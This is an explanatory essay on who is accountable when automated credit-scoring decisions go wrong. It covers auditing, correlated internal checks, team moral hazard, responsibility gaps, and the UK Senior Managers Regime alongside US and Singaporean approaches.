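*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that using a model can make decisions easier to audit than leaving them all to people. If an underwriter refuses a woman a loan, an auditor cannot rerun the decision with a man's name on the form. The underwriter may give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, or may not know the real reason. With a model, the auditor can change one input and see what happens to the score, for as many applicants as she likes. The model's builders also had to specify what it predicts, which facts it could use and which past cases it learned from, and an outsider can question each of those choices.

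The Earnest case gives this some support, because investigators could identify the default rate at an applicant's college as the input that caused the harm. If loan officers had distrusted certain colleges instead, the attorney general would have had to infer their distrust from a pattern of refusals.

Kleinberg and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by itself. The lender has to keep the training data, the objective and the list of inputs its developers considered, and somebody outside the modelling team must have the right to see them. The auditor also has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The example lender could meet these conditions for its tree model but not for the tool that drafts credit memos, because a bank that rents a language model usually has no access to the training data and may lose the version it used when the maker retires it.

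The argument also covers only the model, but an underwriter refused the nurse. The auditor can use the scores to compare underwriters' decisions. Suppose underwriters approved 60% of 200 men scored at 18%, but only 45% of 200 women with the same score. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The bank statements might explain it, or the score might mean different things for men and women, but the auditor would know which files to read. Without scores, she would first have to work out which men and women were comparable.

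### Auditors who help design the controls

An auditor who learns that a new system will store only the "irregular deposits" flag should raise the problem before launch, when it is easy to add the transactions behind the flag. The Institute of Internal Auditors classes this as advisory work and permits it as long as auditors take on no management responsibility. Advice makes up about a quarter of audit work, according to the *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, a survey by the institute's research arm, the Internal Audit Foundation.

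The conflict arises a year later, when the same auditor tests the record she helped design and overlooks its flaws. The institute calls this self-review bias. Under its standards, auditors must not assess activities they were responsible for, and are presumed to have lost their objectivity if they were responsible within the past 12 months. If auditors only gave advice, the head of audit must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise a later review and choose staff accordingly.

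Some in the industry want auditors to be more involved in designing controls. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* (2026), from a company that sells audit software, urges them to "co-create" governance and assurance frameworks with IT staff and data scientists. An auditor can reasonably tell the credit risk team that she will need the supplier's label version to reconstruct a decision. But if she chooses which fields to log, writes the logging rule and approves it, she is partly responsible for the control, and somebody else should test it.

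### Finding auditors who can do the work

Separating the adviser from the tester takes at least two auditors who understand models, and many banks may not have them. IDM reports that APRA found audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI. In Europe, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Banks were working to ensure that risk, compliance and audit teams oversaw AI adequately, but the supervisor thought more work might be needed.

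Surveys of audit leaders also suggest that many teams are poorly equipped to audit AI. Optro found that 28% of leaders were confident in their teams' ability to audit AI risks. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, 55% of 373 leaders cited too few skilled staff as an obstacle and 57% cited a lack of suitable tools. However, that survey was about detecting fraud, and Optro was a partner in it under its former name, AuditBoard. Optro sells tools to auditors, so it benefits when they believe they lack them.

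Budgets seem to constrain internal audit less at banks than elsewhere. In the Internal Audit Foundation's 2026 survey, 9% of audit teams in financial services reported a budget cut, compared with 19% across all industries, and 40% of the financial services teams reported an increase.

Auditors are being trained in AI, but much of the training teaches them to use it in their own work rather than to audit it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* describes an exception at the insurer MetLife, where auditors practise testing AI controls on a real case. The article also quotes Stefan Lundborg, a former head of audit at a Swedish university, who warns that AI tools may be poorly documented and that auditors need to know the data as well as the model. The nurse's case supports this warning, because the file looked odd only to someone who knew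 what the supplier meant by "wages".

Several of the tests above need less expertise than the surveys might suggest. Anyone who can run a program can replay a score, and comparing monthly inputs can be done in a spreadsheet. Judging whether developers chose a suitable training objective is harder, and the standards let an audit team hire outside experts for it. The team could also recruit one of the bank's own model developers, but she could not audit the consumer model she helped to build.

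## Why every team's check can pass and the decision still be wrong

Seven groups of people have done their part by the time the auditors open the nurse's file, and each can show that it followed its own rules. The refusal was still a mistake by the lender's own standard, because without the supplier's new wage labels his PD would have been 14%, which is below break-even.

| Team | What it checked | Why the check passed | What the team took for granted |
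|---|---|---|---|
| Origination | The application was complete and he had agreed to share his bank data | He had filled in every field | The supplier had read his transactions correctly |
| Information security | The data came from the right sender, encrypted and in the usual format | It did | New labels were a matter for the business |
| Credit risk | The model was validated and its inputs were stable | The stability index was 0.023, far below 0.1 | Each input still meant what it had meant in training |
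| Underwriter | His payslip matched the form, and his PD was above break-even | The payslip was genuine, and 18% is more than 16.7% | The score had counted all his pay |
| Compliance | The letter gave the model's real reasons | Irregular deposits had in fact raised his PD | His deposits really were irregular |
| Internal audit | A sample of files followed policy | Score, decision and letter agreed | The stored inputs were right |
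| Senior management | The other teams reported no breaches | There were none to report | Together, the checks covered the whole decision |

Nobody was responsible for checking whether "wages" still meant what it had meant in the loans the model was trained on. Each assumption in the last column is reasonable to make about a colleague's work.

Four causes can lead to a wrong decision even when every team's check passes. The teams may rely on the same evidence, or they may have too little to gain from looking further. They may test for something that holds at each step but not for the whole process. Or some people may have control while others have the knowledge.

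### When the checks share their evidence

Managers tend to add checks on the theory that a fault has to get past all of them. If five independent checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2^5 = 0.00032

or 0.032%, about one fault in 3,000. But if all five teams rely on one supplier document, they may all miss the same faults, and the figure can reach 20%. The lender then pays for five checks and gets the protection of one.

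Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let c be the share of faults for which the teams depend on the same evidence, so that they all catch the fault or all miss it. Then

Chance that all five miss = c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2^5

If c is only 10%, the chance that all five teams miss an error is 2.03%, more than 60 times what it would be if their checks were independent. If the teams share all their evidence, the chance is 20%, and adding a sixth team that reads the same document doesn't reduce it. A sixth team with its own source and the same 20% miss rate would cut it to 4%.

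In the nurse's case, the model, the stability report, the refusal letter and the audit sample all relied on the supplier's labels. The underwriter also relied on them if she read a summary of his account sorted by label. The raw bank statements, which didn't depend on the labels, would have shown her regular payments from a second hospital. The machine-tool maker's file had the same weakness, since its rating, memo and credit review all came from one spread of the accounts.

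The shared source can also be a person. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk control staff inquired several times into irregularities in his trades, but their checks depended on his own answers, which were untruthful, and nobody challenged him forcefully enough.

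### The check that no team will pay for

A daily test with invented bank accounts would probably have caught the new labels. Suppose the test costs 30,000 a year and saves the lender 100,000 in wrong decisions and the work of correcting them. The lender should run it, because it would gain 70,000. But if five teams each bear a fifth of any loss through their budgets and bonuses, a team that runs the test spends 30,000 to save itself 20,000, so no team runs it.

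Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem. In the set-up, which Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, restates, the team's earnings depend on everyone's effort, but members can observe only the total and not how hard anyone else worked. For the best overall result, each member should keep adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns for the team. A member who receives a share s of the earnings stops sooner:

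Best for the team: marginal cost of effort = extra earnings

Chosen by the member: marginal cost of effort = s × extra earnings

The two match only if s is 1. When members divide the earnings among themselves, their shares add up to 1, so they can't all have a share of 1.

Holmstrom's solution needs someone outside the group who can set rewards and penalties that need not add up to what the group earned or lost. Senior management could, for example, charge each of the five teams for the full 100,000 loss. Any team would then gain by spending 30,000 to prevent it, and if the loss still happened, the lender would collect 500,000 in penalties.

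The teams must still settle which of them runs the test, and each would prefer that another do it. Suppose they can't agree, and each decides at random whether to run it. A team is indifferent between running and skipping the test when there is a 30% chance that the other four all skip it, because running it then saves 30,000 on average, exactly what it costs. At those odds, all five skip the test about 22% of the time.

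The case for penalties on this scale also assumes that staff don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's scheme does not generally produce the best effort when staff are risk-averse. He also studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one team member after a poor result. It works in more situations than any other contract that balances the budget, but a bank that used it might struggle to recruit department heads.

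A fifth is a high estimate of each team's share of the loss. The security team would pay for the test from its own budget but would probably bear none of the lost profit on the nurse. But the theory covers only money and effort, and many people do careful work out of pride or because a supervisor may ask to see it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why teams neglect a check nobody has asked for than why they would skip one on the official list.

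### When each step is consistent and the result is not

If every team tests something that does not carry over to the whole, more effort would not help. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) give a short proof that this can happen in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they write in their own names and do not claim that the bank uses the systems they describe.

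Their counterexample has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. The lender knows less about one group because its members have thin files, with few past loans or cards on record. Its scoring system is cautious and deducts points when it is unsure:

Cautious score = estimated ability to repay − caution × uncertainty

The system approves everyone whose cautious score reaches the cut-off. Its control tests whether two applicants with the same cautious score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision. They always do, so the system passes this test on every application.

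In this example, ability to repay follows a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 65 points and a standard deviation of 10 (higher is better). The cut-off is 60. The system deducts 2 points for an ordinary file and 6 for a thin one. We assume the estimates themselves are accurate, to isolate the effect of the deduction.

| | Ordinary files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 65 | 65 |
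| Deduction for uncertainty | 2 | 6 |
| Ability needed for approval | 62 | 66 |
| Distance of that level from the average, in standard deviations | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 46% |

Without the deduction, the system would approve 69% of both groups. With it, the ratio of approval rates is 0.74, below the usual US warning level of 0.8. An applicant with an ability of 64 is approved with an ordinary file but refused with a thin one. The consistency test can't detect this because it compares people only after the deduction. If 60 is also the lender's break-even point, the lender is rejecting profitable loans as well.

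De la Chica Rodríguez and his colleagues also simulated 200 credit-scoring components in 20 runs of 400 steps each. Both groups were again equally creditworthy, but the estimates for thin-file applicants were about twice as noisy. The components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, although no component failed its own check. In a second version, a monitor tracked the gap across all the components. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor restricted a tenth of them and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

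The 41 points come from a simulation and are not a forecast for any bank. The researchers built it so that each component became, on average, a little more cautious at every step, which largely explains why the gap widened. They say the effect sizes won't transfer to real lending. Their monitor also worked from the exact gap and acted at once, while a US lender often has to estimate which group an applicant belongs to. And they did not measure what the corrections would cost the business.

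One model with one cut-off gives the same 62% and 46% as the counterexample's 200 components, so the problem is at least as relevant to the example lender's single tree model as to a bank that uses many AI agents. In both cases, somebody has to count approvals across all applicants, since no test of single decisions does that.

Another of their simulations tested how early a monitor could warn of a violation. A system chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and the other measured how far the mix of actions had moved from what the firm expected. The second gave a typical warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for the first, but the researchers had designed the simulation so that the harmless actions shifted first. At the example lender, a similar monitor could detect that irregular deposits had become a more common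 reason for refusal, but it would miss any error that left the mix unchanged.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The nurse may also want to know who was at fault for the refusal of his loan. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a common view among philosophers that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. On this view, neither the underwriter nor the supplier's engineers were responsible, because the underwriter decided on the loan without knowing about the new label, and the engineers who knew about it had no say in the loan.

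The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) rejects the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole, in favour of examining what each person did. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies the same approach to large organisations. Under this approach, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their action or omission helped to cause it, provided they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

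Many of the usual excuses are then weak. "Someone else would have done it" can't excuse anybody, because everyone in the organisation could say it, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager is still responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee exactly if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The head of information security could hardly have predicted trouble with night-shift pay, but a competent manager would know that suppliers change their categories and would expect a change to affect some scores sooner or later.

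Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. Even after we assign every individual fault, the harm may be greater than all of them together. At the lender, one team failed to ask about a label and another failed to watch a daily count. Both faults were small, but they affected about 2,100 applicants within six weeks.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The nurse's refusal looks more like fragmented responsibility. The supplier changed a label without warning its customers, the modelling team relied on an input it did not monitor, and the underwriter may have skipped the statements. The lender can name all of these people, but none of them can answer to the nurse for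 the refusal as a whole.

De la Chica Rodríguez and his colleagues cite a proof that it is computationally very hard, in general, to tell whether a procedure with many decision-makers has such gaps. But a lender with seven teams can find many of its own gaps by filling in a table like the one above.

Machines that learn may also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. As Santoni de Sio (2021) recounts, Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold either of them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. Some philosophers dismiss the gap as a false problem, while others think new technical or legal tools could close it.

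Matthias's argument is not very convincing for the example lender's model. The trees don't change between versions, and a developer can run any application through them to see the result. The lender also still has its old scorecard, so it could stop using the model. Managers who choose a system they can't predict can still foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, and on Thompson's view that is enough to make them answerable for how they prepared for its errors. The argument is stronger for an AI agent that changes its methods as it works, although even then someone decided to let it do so.

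The gradual loss of human skill may matter more in practice. De la Chica Rodríguez and his colleagues point out that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgement for years can't meaningfully review an automated decision. They want banks to measure staff's competence before automating their work, and to give them regular practice on realistic cases afterwards. Otherwise, an underwriter could keep her approval limit and her place in the process for a decade while losing the ability to judge an application.

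### What critics saw before machine learning

Much of this was familiar before lenders used machine learning. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report after the financial crisis and the scandal over rigged Libor interest rates, concluded that the three lines model "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become unclear, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. In much of the system, people followed procedures without using judgement.

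Senior bankers' two main excuses were that they hadn't known and that everyone had taken the decision together. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the second excuse "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it. The commission also criticised how people treated models, attributing part of the crisis to ignorance and too much faith in mathematical precision among senior managers and regulators.

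The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors welcomed these findings and read them as criticism of banks for blurring the lines. Internal auditors had an obvious interest in that reading, but it has some support, since the commission did want banks to keep the lines separate and give control staff more authority. It also thought reorganisation alone was very unlikely to prevent future failures.

Arndorfer and Minto wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. They found four weaknesses in the three lines model, all of which the example lender could have had with its old scorecard:

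| Weakness they found in 2015 | What a machine-learning model changes |
|---|---|
| The pay of front-line staff depends on revenue | Very little |
| Control staff come to share the views of the business | Very little, unless they also share its tools |
| Control staff lack the skills to challenge complex models | A consumer loan now depends on a model that is as hard to read as those once found mainly in trading and capital calculations |
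| Auditors misjudge which areas are risky | A small change to data can alter thousands of lending decisions without looking like a credit matter |

Even a good audit can come too late. At the Swiss bank UBS, internal auditors found weak controls at a desk that traded US mortgage derivatives, but they took months to finish their report.

To address these weaknesses, Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line made up of external auditors and supervisors, who would share more information with internal auditors. Outsiders may notice problems that insiders have come to overlook. But the paper also reports that the Federal Reserve encourages its examiners to rely on internal auditors' work. Examiners who do so depend on the third line's evidence, so they add much less protection than an independent fourth check would.

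In 2023 FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, still found knowledge confined to separate teams and disputes over who was accountable under the model. It also found excessive duplication. Duplicate checks can leave a bank with too little protection if they rely on the same evidence.

AI makes some of these old problems worse. One wrong input can affect many applicants, and teams may also begin to use the same AI for their own checks. If compliance and internal audit both ask one language model to summarise the nurse's file, and the model leaves out the second hospital, they will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

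AI agents add a risk that scorecards never had. De la Chica Rodríguez and his colleagues warn that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. In the machine-tool maker's case, one agent might be allowed to correct the accounts, another to recalculate the rating, and a third to raise a credit limit whenever the rating improves. Together they could increase the bank's lending without a credit committee's approval.

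### Testing the idea of a single owner

One remedy is to put one person in charge of every step of a consumer credit decision, from the supplier's data to the refusal letter and any complaint that follows. This could be the head of consumer lending, who is already responsible for the loans.

The remedy helps most with incentives. If she bears the full 100,000, a test that costs 30,000 is clearly worth running, and arranging it is clearly her job. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) also treats declaring one person responsible as a possible solution to free riding. Management would have to charge her for wrongly refusing good applicants as well as for defaults, or she would have no reason to look for people like the nurse.

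Naming an owner can also discourage other teams from running useful tests. If a cheaper test costs 15,000 and saves 100,000, a team that bears a fifth of the loss would run it to save itself 20,000. Once the head of consumer lending bears the whole loss, that team saves nothing and may stop testing. She therefore needs a budget and the right to demand tests from other departments. Without them, making her the owner could leave the lender with fewer checks than before.

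She needs a source of evidence that doesn't pass through the supplier, because the reports the teams already write rely on the same evidence. For example, her staff could phone 60 refused applicants a month and ask how they are paid. If 5% of refused applicants are paid in two parts, the calls would very probably reach at least one of them, who could mention the night shifts that an audit of the same files would miss.

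An owner helps with approval rates because she is responsible for all applicants and can ask for totals by group. She would still need compliance staff to estimate each applicant's group, and someone with authority to decide how large a gap the lender will accept. The 5-point limit in the Santander simulation was just a setting, and no law requires it.

Lost knowledge is the hardest problem for a single owner to solve. No one person can follow supplier contracts, model code and consumer law in detail, and a manager who is expected to do so may become a convenient person to blame. Thompson considers it unfair to punish people for what they couldn't have prevented. He also thinks such punishment works badly, because penalties are less likely to change behaviour when people don't believe the fault was theirs.

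Thompson would instead appoint overseers responsible for the organisation's design, with a duty to look for structural faults and to fix them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame for a later failure, even if many people contributed to it. The overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation usually have friends and careers in it. Thompson also thinks adding this duty to an existing manager's job isn't enough, so solving the problem of many hands would require more people.

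The example lender could combine the two ideas. The head of consumer lending would own the outcome, and a small unit that earns no bonus from lending would keep the table of assumptions up to date. For each assumption, it would record who would notice if the assumption stopped being true, and the head of consumer lending would have to fill any blanks. She could order a validation or a compliance test but not decide its result, because she still earns revenue from the loans. Neither Thompson nor Holmstrom compared lenders that had such an owner with lenders that didn't, so this arrangement is a reasonable guess based on theory and past failures.

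If the nurse complained under this arrangement, the underwriter would have to say whether she had read his bank statements, and the head of consumer lending would have to explain why nobody was checking the labels.

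## Senior management: naming someone who answers for the outcome

A British bank has to decide in advance who would answer for an outcome. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed in 2013 that banks assign each important responsibility to a particular person. Parliament turned the proposal into the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, since December 2019.

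### How the UK regime works

A bank divides responsibility for its business among its most senior people, such as the chief executive and the heads of risk, compliance and operations. A regulator must approve each of them before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they answer for, and the bank keeps a map of how the statements fit together. At many smaller non-bank lenders, the heads of risk and technology need no approval, so the regulators can hold only the chief executive and a few others to account.

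Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, reviewed the regime as part of a study of AI for the regulator's board. As Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, explains, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in the areas assigned to them. To punish a manager for failing in this duty, the regulator has to prove three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
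2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which it did so.
3. She did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. The FCA judges the steps a manager took by what she knew or should have known at the time. It can fine her or ban her from the industry, and her employer is not allowed to pay the fine.

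The regulators can also act against a manager who breaks their conduct rules, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA looks for personal culpability in these cases, meaning that she acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

The first of the three points is hard to establish in the nurse's case. A lender may generally refuse anyone, as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully, so a mistaken refusal is not in itself a breach. The FCA would probably have to argue that the bank had poor controls or had breached the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The case would be simpler if the faulty labels had made people look richer than they were, because the bank might then have broken the rules on checking that borrowers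 can afford their loans. The regime therefore gives managers more reason to worry about bad loans, which already show up as losses in the bank's accounts, than about wrongly refused applicants.

### Four managers and one lending model

Suppose the example lender is a British bank, and the FCA asks about the six weeks in which the supplier labelled second wages as transfers. Four senior managers share the model:

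| Manager | What they could have known | What they could have done | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of consumer lending | Her decisions depended on a supplier's categories, and suppliers change their categories | Paid for a daily test with invented accounts | Specialists had told her the model was sound |
| Chief risk officer | Irregular deposits had a large effect on scores | Asked for a daily count of applicants flagged for them | The stability index was far below the usual warning level |
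| Head of technology | The contract did not oblige the supplier to announce new labels | Insisted on notice of any change in what a field means | The data arrived on time and in the right format |
| Head of compliance | More refusals were citing irregular deposits | Asked the credit risk team why | Each stated reason matched the model |

None of the four could reasonably have known on the first morning. But the duty also covers a continuing breach, and the daily count of flags would have jumped immediately from about 100 to 150. The fault would have affected 350 applicants if the bank had found it after a week. The other 1,750 applied over the next five weeks, and the defences in the last column get weaker with each week that nobody checked.

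A different fault in the same model would make different people answerable. When the developer counted every past default twice, the chief risk officer could have asked before launch whether 18 of every 100 borrowers given an 18% chance of default had defaulted. He would struggle to explain why nobody ran this ordinary test, but the head of technology would have almost nothing to answer for.

Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall first on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and on the chief risk officer. But they doubt that other managers could avoid responsibility by blaming those two. A manager responsible for handling credit applications properly stays responsible when software handles them. As a result, four managers can be answerable for one refused application, even though the regime was designed to name one person for each duty.

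The law firm also describes a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after advisers warned her that it would sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody could fully prevent this. The tool cuts the time to reach a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. Addleshaw Goddard see strong arguments that she is not "personally culpable" for approving it, but they concede that "the matter is arguable" under the present rules.

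By coincidence, 5% is also the share of the example lender's applicants who are paid in two parts. The head of consumer lending could defend her decision to use the model on the same grounds. She would find it harder to defend her supervision in the sixth week, because by then a simple count would have revealed a pattern in the failures. It seems right to judge the approval of a model separately from its supervision, and to be more forgiving about the approval.

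### What Parliament and the regulators said

David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, told MPs on the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that "somebody is on the hook" whenever a firm deploys technology (*Oral evidence*, 2025). That person could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit, and he saw no need for a new senior post for AI. He also said that "I did not understand it" was not a defence, although only about a third of firms had told the regulators that they fully understood the AI they used.

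Geale did not expect his supervisors to inspect individual models, and he doubted that they could spot a rogue piece of data. They look instead at customers' complaints, ombudsman cases and whether firms can show the outcomes they intended. This is sensible for supervisors who oversee around 50,000 firms, but it would not have helped the nurse much. Applicants rarely complain about a fault they can't see, so the FCA would have depended on the bank's managers to find it.

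Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that nobody fully understands these models, so how well managers need to understand them should depend on the risk. Where the risk is material, he said, their understanding has to be almost complete. Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited models of mortgage-backed securities in 2007, recalled that he had no idea what was in them. Hall replied that the firms that lost most had not realised how heavily their results depended on one assumption, that mortgages in different places would not all fail together. By this standard, a head of consumer lending should know that her results depend on what a supplier labels as wages, though she doesn't need to read several hundred decision trees.

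The Treasury Committee, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), was less satisfied than its witnesses. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it concluded in January that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability and on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools and that fear of personal liability might be holding back adoption.

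The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) summarises an earlier consultation in which respondents thought that firms' governance and the existing rules on senior managers were enough to deal with the risks. Mills, who received 140 written submissions, reports that no firm wanted to change how those rules assign accountability. Firms would bear the cost of any new rules, which weakens this agreement as evidence that the existing ones are enough.

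Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA keep the regime and clarify how it applies. He sorts uses of AI into five levels by what is left for people to do:

| Level | What the person does | How Mills thinks the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| 2. Collaborator | Works alongside AI | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | Decides on the AI's recommendation | Works well, but may need real challenge of the output |
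| 4. Approver | Authorises what the AI has prepared | Oversight becomes harder |
| 5. Observer | Monitors while the AI acts within set limits | Accountability is clear "but harder to exercise" |

Mills describes the top of this scale with AI agents in mind, but some of the example lender's decisions already fit it. Its 200 referred cases a day are at level 3, and the 800 that the software decides alone fit level 5. The clear cases under the old scorecard also fit level 5, and the regime worked for them, presumably because managers could read the scorecard. The difficulty at level 5 therefore seems to come from combining automatic decisions with a model that managers can't read. Mills expects that less opaque models and better testing tools could reduce it.

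He also argues for holding individuals to account, because a firm in a technology race may treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager can't dismiss a threat to her own career so easily. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, responded that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI, according to the FCA. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm likewise expected the regime to stay as it was, with clarification to follow for autonomous AI.

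Some of that clarification came in the FCA's observations of 19 October 2026, which give examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They create no new duties, according to an article on Mondaq (2026). The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. The board should set the firm's risk appetite and receive regular information about outcomes, and risk, compliance and audit staff should have the authority to intervene.

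The National Law Review reports that when firms deployed tools before deciding who governed them, adding the governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. For example, suppose the bank names an owner in June for the tool that prepares corporate credit files. The tool has been adding back unusual costs since January, as it did with the machine-tool maker's 400,000, and committees have approved loans on the resulting figures. The new owner can change the setting, but nobody judged whether those costs were one-offs, so she can't name anyone who made that decision.

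Going by these accounts, the FCA has met only part of the committee's request. A manager now has a list of things to do, but she still doesn't know how much testing is enough. If the bank runs invented accounts through the supplier's system once a month, and a fault appears the day after a test, the FCA could plausibly argue either that she took reasonable steps or that she didn't.

### Whether anyone has been punished

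No UK regulator appears to have published a penalty against a senior manager for a failure of AI or of a credit model. Geale told the committee that the FCA had taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term credit firm because the firm did not adequately understand its algorithm. When an MP asked about AI specifically, he said he was not aware of any case where the FCA had told a firm that its management was not up to the task.

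The closest precedent is a computer migration at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly, and that the bank had relied on the supplier's assurances about its readiness without checking them enough. The head of technology at the example lender would be in a similar position if he accepted a data supplier's promises in the same way. But TSB's customers could see at once that something was wrong, while a loan applicant may not notice an error in a supplier's data.

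The case took five years, so the lack of penalties over AI in 2026 could simply mean it is too early. But lenders have used credit scorecards throughout the life of the regime, and apparently nobody has been punished over one either. Managers may have supervised them well, or regulators may rarely find a model failure that both broke the rules and was clearly one person's fault.

### The United States and Singapore

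The United States has no equivalent regime. The board answers for the bank as a whole, and supervisors press the bank to fix problems. Federal agencies advise banks to name individuals for each stage of a model's life, but the advice is not binding.

American regulators can still punish individual bankers, sometimes more heavily than British ones do. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed in January 2020 to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking over the bank's sales practices. To ban someone who contests it, however, an agency must generally show misconduct that caused harm or brought a gain, and either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. An executive's failure to ask about wage labels is far from enough to meet that test. The British regulator needs to prove less about the executive's state of mind, and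 it can use the statement of responsibilities to identify whom to question.

Singapore's proposal focuses more on the organisation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened consultation on its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025. Under the proposed text, boards and senior managers are responsible for overseeing AI, and an institution with material exposure to AI risk should have a group from several departments to oversee it. The institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. The example lender's model would rate high on reliance, since software decides 800 of every 1,000 applications. The corporate tool should also appear in the inventory, so somebody would have to describe what it now does.

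Under separate MAS guidelines on individual accountability, in force since September 2021, institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, though it can count against the institution when MAS assesses its risks. A manager in Singapore therefore has a named responsibility, as her British counterpart does, but not the same personal legal duty. For the wage labels, the group from several departments might help more than the legal duty, because it would bring together the person who knows about the supplier's contract and the person who knows which inputs matter.

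### What a named person adds

The main reason to name someone is what she will do before anything goes wrong. The head of technology has little reason to ask how a label affects a PD, and the credit risk team has little reason to read a supplier's contract. A manager who may have to explain the result to a regulator has reason to do both, and she has the rank to bring the two teams together. Geale believes that firms are adopting AI cautiously because "the buck stops with an individual", although he gave the committee no comparison with firms where it doesn't.

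The size of the fines can't account for much of this caution. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that a hidden fault will lead to a fine of 80,000. The expected cost to her is

0.02 × 80,000 = 1,600

which is probably less than the bonus she would lose by delaying a launch. The investigation and the damage to her career must weigh more heavily. She can also reduce both risks in ways that do nothing for applicants, for instance by keeping the old scorecard although it ranks people less accurately, or by paying consultants for a reassuring report.

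The strongest argument against naming someone comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to crush in a collision to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, which protects the technology's reputation even though that person may have had little control over what happened.

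One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

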